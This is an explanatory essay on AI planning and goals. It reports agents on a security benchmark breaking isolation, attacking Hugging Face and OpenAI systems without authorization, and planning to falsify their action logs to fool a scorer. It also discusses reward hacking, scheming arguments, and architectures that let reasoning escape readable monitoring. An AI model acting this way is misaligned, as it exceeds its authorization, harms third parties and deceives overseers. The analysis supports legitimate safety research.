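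Some of the agents bypassed their isolation and set up a message board on a shared internal service. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

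According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. After Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, others kept attacking OpenAI's own systems and had taken over a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

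The agents organised much of this themselves. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments to others, and Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Agents claimed ownership of tasks, asked each other to hold off and vetoed proposals. When one accidentally impersonated another, they began signing messages cryptographically. Their coordination often went wrong. For example, one agent announced a risky action, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and took their silence as consent.

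### What were they trying to do?

Some of the exercises were impossible because the flaw the agent had to use couldn't produce the flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board.

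Greenblatt estimates that the agents took four hours to develop a universal cheat. But agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to fool this check, including falsifying the records of their own actions. As part of that search, they attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find clues there about how the scorer worked.

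OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the flags they already had would have passed.

LLM-Modulo's checkers are meant to fix this weakness. The agents found out within moments whether an attempt to break into a computer had worked, but they had almost no way to tell whether their larger plan made sense, because a run ended once the agent submitted its answer. Hundreds of agents passed on the same false belief, and adding more agents didn't correct it.

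The agents wanted a passing score, but the two accounts differ somewhat on how they hoped to get one. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions to their exercises. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% seemed to be looking for information about the scorer, and about 30% for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

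### Which parts of a dangerous plan were present?

The attack had many steps and nobody directed them, so it meets that part of the earlier definition of a dangerous autonomous plan. But the reported damage is far below the thresholds for serious harm that the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used.

| Ingredient | How far the agents had it |
|---|---|
| A goal that stays put | Partly. Most wanted a passing score, but some drifted into helping the group for its own sake. |
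| A model of the world | Good for software, wrong about the scorer |
| Lookahead | Often short. Many joined the attack in the hope of finding something useful. |
| Execution over many steps | Yes, over several days |
| Recovery from errors | Yes, especially as a group |
| Access | Yes, and they gained much of it themselves |
| Evading people | Rarely. They mostly tried to get past automated checks. |

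The row on lookahead matters most for the argument that models can't plan far enough to be dangerous. No person or agent seems to have planned the attack in advance. When agents found an opening, they told the others and looked for the next one. With tools and a shared memory, the group got deep into another company's systems without any single agent needing a long plan.

The incident is also the best evidence so far on whether later runs carry out earlier plans. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same exercise and a much bigger budget, and the newcomer based several large projects on them. Another agent suggested an experiment to learn how the scorer worked, but dropped its own attempt because it decided the risk to its score was too great. The idea largely lapsed for about a day, until the newcomer assigned it to others, and on 11 July one of them got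 a partial answer. In a single chain of sessions, the experiment might have ended when the agent that suggested it changed its mind.

Some of those experiments risked ending the run of the agent that carried them out. In one case, an agent tried something that others had encouraged and never came back. The rest soon warned each other not to repeat it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have reached alone. They can't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

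Later runs also changed plans, as the argument about notes would lead us to expect. One agent asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. But OpenAI also describes an agent that wrote that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A third agent noted in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary".

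So agents can now keep a harmful project going across many runs, at least for a few days and in a group whose members can replace each other. The incident doesn't show that a single agent could do the same, or that a group could keep it up for months against people who knew about it.

### Were they only doing what they were told?

On a sceptical reading, the agents were trying to pass a test OpenAI had set them, in an environment OpenAI had built badly. In July, Fortune (2026) described an AI that didn't know it was hacking and "was just completing a task". OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible exercises, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Many of the protections OpenAI uses for its public products were also missing. OpenAI later measured how likely a model was to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that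 adding the instructions and software ChatGPT uses could cut the rate by a factor of more than 100.

That last figure is a good reason not to assume that ordinary chatbots are about to do the same thing. The claim that the agents didn't know what they were doing is less well supported. Under their instructions, only the specified flaw counted. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and one noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began joined in, while a few refused. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

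These findings rest largely on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of the transcripts, because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Sol made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and was one of the models that took part in the attack. But OpenAI quotes similar reasoning in its own account, so the conclusion that some agents recognised they were out of bounds doesn't depend on Sol's analysis alone.

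A model can also carry habits from one environment into the next, so bad environments explain less of its behavior than they seem to. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. In one training task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. It had briefly questioned in its reasoning whether this was allowed. OpenAI says that such rewards may have made the model more likely to cheat in the security tests.

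The dispute is largely about why the agents did it. But an inability argument is about what a system can do, so showing that the agents had an innocent motive, or no goals of their own, doesn't defend it. If agents can get this far while trying to pass a badly designed test, someone who wanted to attack a company could give them that goal directly. Companies also create badly built environments all the time by giving agents impossible tasks, broad permissions and poor supervision, usually because nobody has noticed the problem.

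A model's surroundings can add limits as well as abilities. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, but that system wasn't running on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier chances to step in. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool flagged unusual activity, and OpenAI staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

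## Does a language model have goals to plan for?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them. Their innocent motive can't support the argument that models are unable to plan, but it might support the third claim about limits, that a language model has no goals of its own to plan for. If that is true, a model could plan very well and still never start a harmful project unless somebody's instructions led it to.

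The claim was most convincing when developers trained models only to predict text. They now also train models to get results, which weakens the claim considerably.

### Training on the next word

Suppose a network in pre-training is processing a war novel and reaches the words "The general ordered a". The next word is "retreat". The penalty is about 1.39 if the network gave "retreat" a probability of 25%, and about 0.69 if it gave 50%. The penalty doesn't depend on who wins the battle or what a reader does after finishing the book.

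The network's prediction doesn't affect the rest of the novel either. If the network is almost sure the next word is "charge" but the novel has "retreat", it must then predict what follows "retreat". So in pre-training, a network never gains anything by picking a word to influence what comes later. Researchers call this kind of training myopic.

Although pre-training doesn't teach the network to plan for its effects on the world, it can still teach it to prepare for later words. Attention passes the numbers computed at early words on to later ones, so the training algorithm adjusts how the early numbers are computed if that would have helped to predict a word fifty tokens later. This may partly explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku had "rabbit" ready before it began the line.

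A system that valued accurate prediction for its own sake could be dangerous. It might steer conversations towards repetitive text that is easy to predict, try to get more computing power, and resist being switched off. But pre-training doesn't reward any of this, because the network's output has no consequences there. Nothing in the training pushes towards such a goal, though it could still arise by accident.

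### Simulated planners

A pre-trained model can still write text full of planning. Given the first page of a diary by someone moving their family from Lisbon to Toronto, it will continue with lists of forms and worries about the landlord. If the diarist is instead a jealous cousin who wants the move to fail, the same model will write out a plan to lose the passports.

A writer called Janus built a theory on this in September 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. According to *Janus' Simulators*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, people who worried about AI in the 2010s had debated which of several designs would be safest, including agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions and genies that carry out orders. Janus argued that GPT was a different kind of system, a simulator. On this view, the diarist and the cousin were characters it simulated.

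On this view, the network is like the laws of physics. The same laws govern a woman saving for a house and a rock rolling down a hill, but the woman's goal is not a goal of the laws. Similarly, the network can continue a story in which a thief's plan succeeds, or one in which a guard catches him in the first chapter. The thief's goal is not a goal of the network, and it lasts only as long as the scene.

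Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) updates the theory for today's chatbots. In pre-training, the model learns to simulate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, so users mostly interact with that character. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* explains that training produces a range of possible Assistants, and that which one appears can depend on the instructions and the conversation so far.

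Anthropic is confident that this explains an important part of how its models behave, but not that it explains everything. Anthropic leaves open whether later training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text, and agency that doesn't belong to any character. The "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, is at the other extreme. In Anthropic's description, this view holds that the network has its own agency and merely plays the Assistant, for reasons outsiders can't understand.

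This question matters less for safety than it seems to. Even if the simulator view is completely right, a simulated character can want things, and a scaffold will carry out whatever commands the character writes. If the jealous cousin has access to the family's email, he can cancel the removal firm, whether or not the network itself wants to harm the family.

### What it takes to predict a planner

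An early objection to the simulator view was that a network might have to do a planner's reasoning to predict what the planner will write. For example, someone guessing a chess player's next move has to look for good moves, and needs more skill to find them when the player is stronger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) goes further, arguing that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. The writer could choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633, but a network predicting the page is given 8,633 first and has to work out the primes. With primes of several hundred digits, no known method could do this in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

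People also spend hours or days on text that the network has to predict one token at a time, with a fixed number of layers for each token. To predict people's mistakes well, a model has to understand both the right answer and how a particular person will get it wrong. So the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

One critic of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that the task of being human isn't capped at human ability either, since more intelligent people do it better. A defender agreed that practically any task, including chess, leaves room for improvement beyond human ability, but said that many people get this wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that GPT was best thought of as a predictor and expected it to become much smarter than people in the limit, but noted that the training objective alone doesn't determine how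 the model does its most useful thinking. A model that mostly copies the steps people write down would be much easier to understand than one that reaches the same words by different steps.

The objection gives a good reason to expect that a text predictor can plan, but not that it will use this ability for anything except prediction. Similarly, an expert on fraud can predict a fraudster's next move without committing fraud.

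*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. If the theory is right, people also learn largely by prediction, and they have goals, so learning by prediction doesn't show that a system has no goals.

The comparison is also incomplete, because people have hunger, pain and pleasure as well as prediction, and these probably explain much of what they want. A model that has only been pre-trained has no equivalent. Outcome-based reinforcement learning comes closer to providing one, since it strengthens whatever led to a reward. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay called the question of what pure prediction can produce "academic in 2024", because developers were already using many other kinds of training.

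### Borrowed goals

A simpler objection is that a person can type in a goal. The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* illustrates this with an imaginary model that seems very safe. It predicts text, has no goals of its own, keeps no memory between runs, and can compute for only about ten seconds at a time.

A user asks a language model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a few lines of code that prompt it for a list of ideas, prompt it to write a program for each idea, and run all the programs. This is a good answer to the question, because a computer with a capable language model on it could try many ideas at once. The model has worked this out without developing a desire for paperclips.

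In the story, the user has read about AI safety and doesn't run the code. The essay imagines what might have happened if they had. The programs might crash, or order far too many paperclips. But one copy of the model might notice that the copies are badly coordinated and write a program to organise them. Another might start saving results in a database. The copies would end up as a well-organised system for getting paperclips, although each still thinks for only ten seconds and none of them wants anything.

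In the essay, this ends in human extinction. That outcome requires a long run of luck and working code, and a thought experiment can't show how likely it is. The model in the story doesn't know what computer it is on, so it has to invent the command for running itself, and the first version of its code would probably fail. But the first step is already real, because agent scaffolds run models in a loop, and an agent can look up the right command or try another one.

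A goal that a model gets from a user or a task can cause as much harm as one of its own, because the harm comes from the model's actions. An agent told to get a family to Toronto by September, whatever it takes, may forge an employer's letter if it notices that a real one would take three weeks, even if it doesn't care about the family or Toronto. Nearly any ambitious goal is also easier to reach with more money, more access and no interruptions.

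Borrowed goals have some safety advantages. A company can refuse harmful requests and ban the people who make them. The goal also normally ends with the task, unless it survives in the agent's notes or in messages to other agents. Most importantly, a model that gets its goal from today's prompt had no reason to protect that goal in last month's safety test. A model with a lasting goal of its own might behave well in the test so that its developers would release it unchanged.

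Good test results are therefore much more reassuring if a model's only goals are the ones people give it. But testers still have to try the goals people will actually give it, including badly written ones, and check whether the model pursues them by harmful means.

### What changes when training rewards results

Outcome-based reinforcement learning removes the myopia of pre-training because it scores whole attempts. Any habit that raises the score becomes more common, whether or not the developers intended it.

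Suppose a model gets coding tasks with automatic tests. In 99% of its attempts it tries to write a proper program, and half of these pass. In the other 1% it cheats by editing the tests so that anything passes. Suppose each round of training makes each strategy's share of the next round's attempts equal to its share of the attempts that passed. Out of 1,000 attempts, 495 proper programs and 10 cheats pass, so the model cheats about 2% of the time in the next round. The odds of cheating double every round. After seven rounds the model cheats more than half the time, and after ten rounds it cheats 91% of the time.

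Real training is messier, but the example shows that for cheating to spread, it has to succeed more often than honest work. If the developers caught and failed 60% of the cheating attempts, cheating would succeed only 40% of the time and would gradually die out. Better honest work would slow the spread. If proper programs passed 90% of the time, the odds of cheating would still grow, but by only 11% per round.

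Developers therefore need to catch cheating often enough that it gives no advantage, which gets harder as tasks get longer. A hundred-line program is quick to check, but a week's work contains many more opportunities to cheat.

The example doesn't show what the model's final goal is. The model may have learned a habit of editing tests, a general goal of finishing tasks, or a goal of raising the score itself. All three produce the same behaviour as long as editing the tests raises the score. They lead to different behaviour later, for instance when the model works for a customer who has no tests to edit. The habit would then have no effect, but a goal of finishing the task could lead the model to ignore the customer's instructions.

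OpenAI saw complex cheating increase during one of the training runs behind its research model, which suggests that real training can have such effects. Alexander Pan's Berkeley dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), also reports that agents often pursue goals that differ from what their operators intended.

When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also began to show signs of wanting to dominate the world and to sabotage work. On the persona account, the model had learned what sort of character cheats and took on the rest of that character's personality too. According to a summary of *The persona selection model*, these side effects went away when the training instructions explicitly asked for cheating. The model seems to have distinguished between cheating because it was asked to and being the sort of character that cheats.

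This weakens the claim that models have no goals to plan for. The cheating was the same in both cases, but the model's behaviour on other tasks depended on whether the developers had asked it to cheat. Training that rewards results can therefore change what a model tends to pursue on unrelated tasks, even if all its tendencies come from characters it learned about in pre-training. In ordinary training, developers don't ask for the cheating they fail to notice, so such cheating looks more like the harmful case.

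Nobody knows whether the persona account will remain accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning. One reader commenting on *The persona selection model* cited the scenario *AI 2027*, in which reinforcement learning has a much larger effect once it uses more computing power than pre-training. A model's character may then come mostly from what succeeds on long tasks, and less from the people in its training text.

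### Does scheming take too much thought?

The most worrying goal would be one that a model deliberately hides. Researchers call a model scheming if it performs well in training to protect long-term goals its developers wouldn't approve of. Such a model needs enough foresight to see that behaving badly now would lead its developers to change it.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written a long report on scheming, argued that this extra reasoning uses computation that could go towards the task. He imagined a network with 1,000 layers that can perform fewer than 10,000 consecutive steps for each input. If the model needs at least ten of those steps to decide to play along before it starts on the task, about 0.1% of its steps don't help with the task. A model that simply does the task can use those steps for it, so training might favour that model.

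Carlsmith was answering what he calls counting arguments. Many different long-term goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, but few goals are the ones its developers want, so a model that behaves well might seem more likely to be a schemer. He replied that training doesn't pick at random from all the models that could do well, so even a small disadvantage might count against schemers.

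A 0.1% disadvantage would remove scheming only slowly, though. If scheming lowered the success rate from 50% to 49.95%, its odds would halve about every 700 rounds in the simplified training described above. In a very long training run, it would almost disappear unless it also brought some small advantage that outweighed the disadvantage.

The argument is weaker for models that write out their reasoning, because they can use a few more sentences and still have all the room they need for the task. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) discusses R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained without any pressure to make its reasoning look harmless. The essay gives a 75% probability that if such a model began its reasoning with a short passage of scheming, the amount of training R1-Zero received wouldn't remove that passage, even with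 a mild penalty for length.

The written reasoning of these models in ordinary training contains no signs of scheming, even though they know a great deal about how AI training works, have plenty of room to plot, and sometimes cheat. The author had expected such signs, or at least hadn't ruled them out, and offers several explanations for their absence.

A reasoning model still gets most of what it knows from pre-training. A few megabytes of example reasoning are enough to teach a pre-trained model to reason like R1, while the knowledge from pre-training takes up terabytes. So the model's reasoning stays fairly close to how people reason in text, and people working hard on a maths problem are seldom plotting against anyone. The same network writes the short answers and the long reasoning, so a pleasant manner in one is likely to carry over to the other.

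Reinforcement learning may also change a model's aims less than the length of the training suggests. The essay estimates that R1 was probably trying as hard as it could after ten of about 10,000 training steps. The rest of the training taught it better ways of doing maths. A model usually can't tell exactly how its developers will score an answer, so training may more easily produce a character that tries hard in the right way than one that first works out what the developers want and then plays along.

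These arguments lowered the author's estimate of the chance of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold, allowing for whatever precautions people take. The author still calls 15% high and supports a ban on developing superintelligence. The essay makes little difference to the author's expectations about systems far more capable than people.

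The estimates are one person's judgement, based on reading the models' written reasoning. They could be wrong if, as Kambhampati's group argues, that text often isn't a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. A commenter on the essay made a similar point, calling the written words the icing and the hidden computation the cake. But if long plots need more consecutive steps than fit into a forward pass, some of the plotting would have to appear in the text.

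### A disagreement about an OpenAI model

The strongest criticism came in the comments on *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, from a researcher who had worked on a study of an experimental OpenAI model. The researcher reported that late in its reinforcement learning, the model tried at length to guess what the reward looked like, in one environment after another. During training, it had become dramatically more aware of its situation, and its reasoning had become harder to read.

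The essayist replied that these examples came from environments designed to tempt the model. In one set, the model has a reason to break a rule and not tell the user. The usual prediction was that a scheming model would scheme without such prompting. The researcher answered that developers would have used these environments to train the model to behave, so a model trying to game them was exactly what people had worried about. In another test, nobody gave the model a goal, and it only found documents saying that a high score would block its release and lead developers to remove some of its knowledge.

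They also disagreed about how legible models' reasoning would be. The author gave a 70% chance that older models such as GPT-4o could understand the topics in at least 99% of the reasoning written by ordinary transformers trained in 2025 and 2026, excluding models deliberately made harder to read. The researcher was willing to bet against something close to this, because the people running the study had spent so much time arguing over what the model meant. Even knowing the topic might not help much, since a model sabotaging safety research and a model doing it properly would both be writing about safety research.

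The two disagreed less about what current models lack. The author accepted that models often "really want to solve the task" and sometimes reason about who is monitoring them, but thought this fell well short of systematic scheming. The researcher thought that R1 had no hidden, harmful goals and wasn't working over long enough periods for its interest in rewards to be a problem yet. The researcher added that developers don't yet often train models on very long tasks, but that many people are working hard to change that.

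If the researcher is right, language models lack long-term goals because of how they are currently trained, and different training could change that. A model trained only on one-hour tasks gets little reward for pursuing outcomes a month away. Training on projects that last for months would reward it for sticking to an aim, protecting its progress and preparing for obstacles. The model might still pursue the aim it was given, but it would have learned much of what it would need to pursue a goal of its own.

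### How much do today's models tell us about later ones?

Some people who expect advanced AI to be very dangerous think the good behaviour of current models is hardly evidence that more advanced systems will be safe. The systems they fear would understand the world as well as people do, choose actions for their consequences and hide their plans. Humans are the only known example of anything like this. People who made this argument about the chatbots of 2023 were willing to accept that language models couldn't plot in this way and so wouldn't pose this danger at any size. But they thought the same limitation would stop the models from making major scientific discoveries on their own, so companies would eventually find a way round it.

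On this view, a chatbot's good behavior is little evidence that it has good goals, because it can't plan well enough to do serious harm. The same limit makes it less useful, so a company that removes the limit to make the chatbot more useful will also remove what keeps it safe.

Critics reply that claims about systems nobody has built also need evidence. An engineer can study a spring by building an electrical circuit because much the same equations describe both. To predict AI behaviour from human behaviour in this way, someone would have to show that future AI systems will develop lasting goals through a process like the one in people. Otherwise the comparison can support almost any conclusion, since humans have fought wars over small differences, but most also care about other people, and they haven't destroyed the world.

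A second reply is that a system can be useful or dangerous without planning silently. A language model might automate most research while doing all its serious planning in text. If so, experiments on today's models are directly relevant to later ones, which would have the same parts. Several of these critics also think the danger is more likely to come from scaffolds and instructions than from hidden planning inside the network. Some still think a catastrophe is quite possible.

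The first group answers that if there is a plausible case that a new kind of system could kill everyone, its developers should have to show that it won't before they build it. This argument is about how much risk to accept, so evidence about today's models can't settle it.

Both sides have a point about the evidence, and how much weight each deserves depends on what the model can do. When a model couldn't carry out a harmful plan anyway, we learn almost nothing about its goals from its good behaviour. GPT-2 never attacked a company, for example, but it wasn't capable of doing so. As a model becomes more capable, we learn more from its choices. The agents on OpenAI's message board were able to attack a company, and most did, while a few refused. Both the attacks and the refusals are evidence about how training shapes behaviour in models that have real options.

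This kind of evidence is still hard to apply to a different design. A developer might correctly show that one kind of language model can't plot silently, and conclude that its models are safe. The developer might later change the architecture to improve performance, still think of the result as a language model, and not notice that the change removed the limit the conclusion depended on.

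## Which changes to the transformer would allow longer hidden planning?

Several newer designs let a model carry results from its last layer back to its first without writing them as readable text. Some small public models already use such designs, and news reports say that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does too.

An ordinary transformer is like a building with one floor for each layer and one room per token on every floor. Attention carries messages from a room up to the next floor, either to the room directly above or to any room further along. In a 60-storey building, a message therefore gets from the ground to the roof in 60 moves, however many rooms each floor has. At the roof, the software picks a token and sends it down to the ground floor, one room further along. Only these tokens go back down, and people can read all of them.

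The model in the earlier example, with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, had an opaque serial depth (the longest chain of dependent steps between two readable points) of 5,160 on a text of 131,072 tokens. The designs below change that number by very different amounts.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, sends its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it picks a token. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, the engineer Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026 with 22 layers. After layer 22, the numbers return to layer 1 and go through all the layers again, so the model does the work of 44 layers but stores the weights of only 22.

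Running the whole stack *k* times for each token multiplies its opaque serial depth by *k*, as Sheffield and colleagues point out. Four loops of the 60-layer model give 4 × 5,160 = 20,640 steps. They expect the depth of ordinary transformers to double every three to four years, so developers would need six to eight years to reach this depth by adding layers.

Extra depth would allow longer hidden planning, and it makes little difference whether it comes from loops or more layers. A 60-layer model that runs twice has about the same depth as a 120-layer model that runs once. But loops are easier to add than layers, and can sometimes be added without retraining the model. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with two opening layers, four shared layers that loop, and two closing layers. They varied the number of loops at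 random during training, so whoever runs the finished model can choose 8, 32 or 64. With 32 loops it has the depth of a 132-layer model, and with 64 it has the depth of a 260-layer model.

According to Raschka, this model's score on a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions stopped improving after about eight loops, but more loops kept helping with maths and programming. He also describes a 2025 study, *Beyond Parameters*, in which looping hardly changed how much a model could memorise but made it better at multi-step maths problems. So looping seems to help most with tasks that, like long plans, need many consecutive steps.

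That doesn't prove a looped model can plan further ahead. In Xu and colleagues' star-graph experiment, a small transformer with 32 layers did no better than one with eight. But loops might work better than extra layers on a task like this, because tracing a line back to the central station means repeating the same move. An ordinary network has to learn that move separately in every layer that uses it, while a looped network could learn it once. Running the star-graph test on a looped model would be an easy way to check.

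Loops might make the hidden work slightly easier to inspect. A model trained with varying numbers of loops must be able to produce a token after any loop, so a monitor could record the token it would have produced after each one. But this gives only one token per loop, which is much less informative than a written line of reasoning.

### When a small number of loops is no limit

Limiting a model to four loops may also limit its hidden reasoning, depending on how the model stores its earlier work.

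A transformer saves some of the numbers it computed for earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache, so that attention can use them without recomputing them. A looped model normally keeps a separate set of numbers for each loop. Loop 1 of a new token reads what earlier tokens saved in loop 1, loop 2 reads what they saved in loop 2, and so on, so information still can't pass from a later loop to an earlier one.

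Keeping a set for every loop takes a lot of memory, so Geiping and colleagues also describe a version that reuses the space. Suppose the 60-layer model loops four times but has room for only two sets. Loop 3 overwrites what loop 1 saved, and loop 4 overwrites what loop 2 saved. When the model starts the first loop for the next token, it reads what it saved in the third loop for the previous token. Information can therefore pass from loop 3 back to loop 1 without going through a readable token. The model can process that information for two more loops, pass it back to loop 1 at the next token, and repeat this for later tokens.

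Each token therefore adds two loops to the longest hidden chain. After 1,000 tokens, the chain has about 1,000 × 2 × 5,160 steps, or just over 10 million. That is 500 times the 20,640 steps we get by counting only the four loops. The model still writes a token after every four loops, but in principle those tokens could be filler while the real reasoning continues in the cache. Sheffield and colleagues agree that with this kind of sharing, depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

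A trained model might not make much use of this route. When Nanbeige's developers had both passes share a cache, the cache used half as much memory but the model performed worse, so the released version has a separate cache for each pass. Still, anyone who offers a model's small number of loops as reassurance also needs to explain how the model stores its intermediate results.

### Recurrent layers

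Looping repeats the computation on a single token, while a recurrent layer keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token.

In the building, a message can now also travel along a floor, stopping in every room. The longest route climbs 60 floors and passes through 131,072 rooms. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the depth of such a network as roughly (*L* + *T*) log *D*, where *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens and *D* the width. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 1.7 million steps for our example, compared with 1,800 for an ordinary transformer by the same rough method.

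However, this is the worst case, and many modern recurrent layers are far from it because they update their summary by a very simple rule. For example, if a savings account earns 1% interest each month and then receives a €100 deposit, you could calculate the balance month by month, or you could combine two months into one rule: multiply by 1.0201 and add €201. Two of these rules combine into a rule for four months, and after 17 rounds of combining, one rule covers 131,072 months. If the bank also charged a fee whenever the balance fell below €500, this would get much harder, because the combined rule would have to cover more and more cases.

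Mamba, a well-known recurrent design, usually runs one token at a time, but its update rule is simple enough that updates for successive tokens can be combined and computed in far fewer consecutive steps. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate it as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. They say the same of DeltaNets, which have a more complicated update rule. The open model Kimi-K3 uses a version of DeltaNets, and the researchers find its extra depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than if its developers had reached the same depth by adding layers.

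### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

A model can gain much more hidden depth if it stops writing its reasoning down. In Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, the model feeds the numbers from its last layer straight back into its first layer after each reasoning step, instead of picking a token. If the 60-layer model takes 1,000 such steps before it answers, its opaque serial depth is 1,000 × 5,160, or 5.16 million.

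Researchers want to try this because a list of numbers can hold far more information than a token. Gemma 3 picks its tokens from a vocabulary of 262,144, so each token carries at most 18 bits. A list of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each has room for 131,072 bits. A model probably couldn't use most of that room, but it might be able to carry several half-finished plans forward at once, whereas writing would make it commit to one.

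Some variants look more readable than they are. One feeds a blend of tokens back into the network, such as 60% "consulate" and 40% "landlord". Another adds new symbols to the vocabulary, whose meanings are learned in training. Sheffield and colleagues treat both as opaque, because the network never learned from human text what such a blend or symbol stands for. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume for their calculation that nobody can read Coconut's intermediate steps, but they note that it might be possible to translate each one into the nearest ordinary token.

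The full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, is a less obvious case because the model still writes out its reasoning. After each token, it passes both the token and the numbers from its last layer to the next step. People can read the tokens, but the reasoning no longer has to go through them. In Raschka's summary, a small model built this way wrote shorter solutions to maths problems and was at least as accurate as before. The solutions were no longer shorter after the developers trained the model to follow instructions. The study didn't test whether the written reasoning had become less faithful, which is what anyone monitoring the model would most need to know.

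### Text diffusion

A text diffusion model works on a whole passage at once. It starts with blanks or noise and revises the passage over a series of steps. A 50-step model might fill in the easy words of a letter first and settle the difficult ones later.

Whether this adds hidden depth depends on what passes from one step to the next. LLaDA and Dream pass on only tokens, some of them still blank. People can read every draft, so the opaque serial depth is that of a single pass. Other designs pass on noisy numbers instead of words, or keep a second set of numbers alongside the text, as Google's DiffusionGemma does. In these designs, 50 steps multiply the depth by 50, which would give 258,000 for a network like our 60-layer example.

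Even readable drafts could be harder to supervise than an ordinary chain of thought. A chain of thought usually explains how one step leads to the next, whereas a draft shows only the text so far. Sheffield and colleagues suspect the drafts would look garbled, and more so if developers trained the models heavily for results. Opaque serial depth doesn't measure this problem.

Researchers at Google DeepMind argue that they can often work out what the hidden numbers in DiffusionGemma represent. Sheffield and colleagues welcome the work but doubt that it can fully replace written reasoning, especially in larger models.

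### Memory that people cannot read

Today's agents mostly keep notes in text, which people can read, so the notes add no opaque depth. A developer could instead let the model save some of its internal numbers and load them again later. The model could then start thinking about a problem on Monday, pick up from the saved numbers on Tuesday, and continue this way for as long as anyone kept running it.

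Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the number of layers, the width and the length of the text then set no limit on depth. Counting how often the model runs would give a limit, but it would probably be too high to be reassuring.

A model can also store information in its own weights. Test-time training keeps adjusting the weights while the model works on a task, so what it worked out earlier can affect what it does later. Sheffield and colleagues count this as opaque memory, and they worry most about versions in which developers also train the model to use the adjustments well. They don't count ordinary training between releases, because that isn't part of how the model reasons about a task.

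The table gives each design's depth, with constant factors left out of the formulas. *C* is the number of hidden reasoning steps.

| Design | How opaque serial depth grows | In the 60-layer example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | 5,160 |
| Looped *k* times, separate caches | *k* times an ordinary transformer | 20,640 for 4 loops |
| Looped, shared cache | In proportion to the tokens written | About 10 million for 1,000 tokens |
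| Recurrent layers, worst case | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | Very roughly 1.7 million |
| Continuous latent reasoning | *C* × *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | 5.16 million for 1,000 steps |
| Text diffusion, only tokens passed on | Same as a single pass | 5,160 |
| Text diffusion with hidden numbers | Number of steps times a single pass | 258,000 for 50 steps |
| Unreadable memory | No limit from *L*, *T* or *D* | Depends on how often the model runs |

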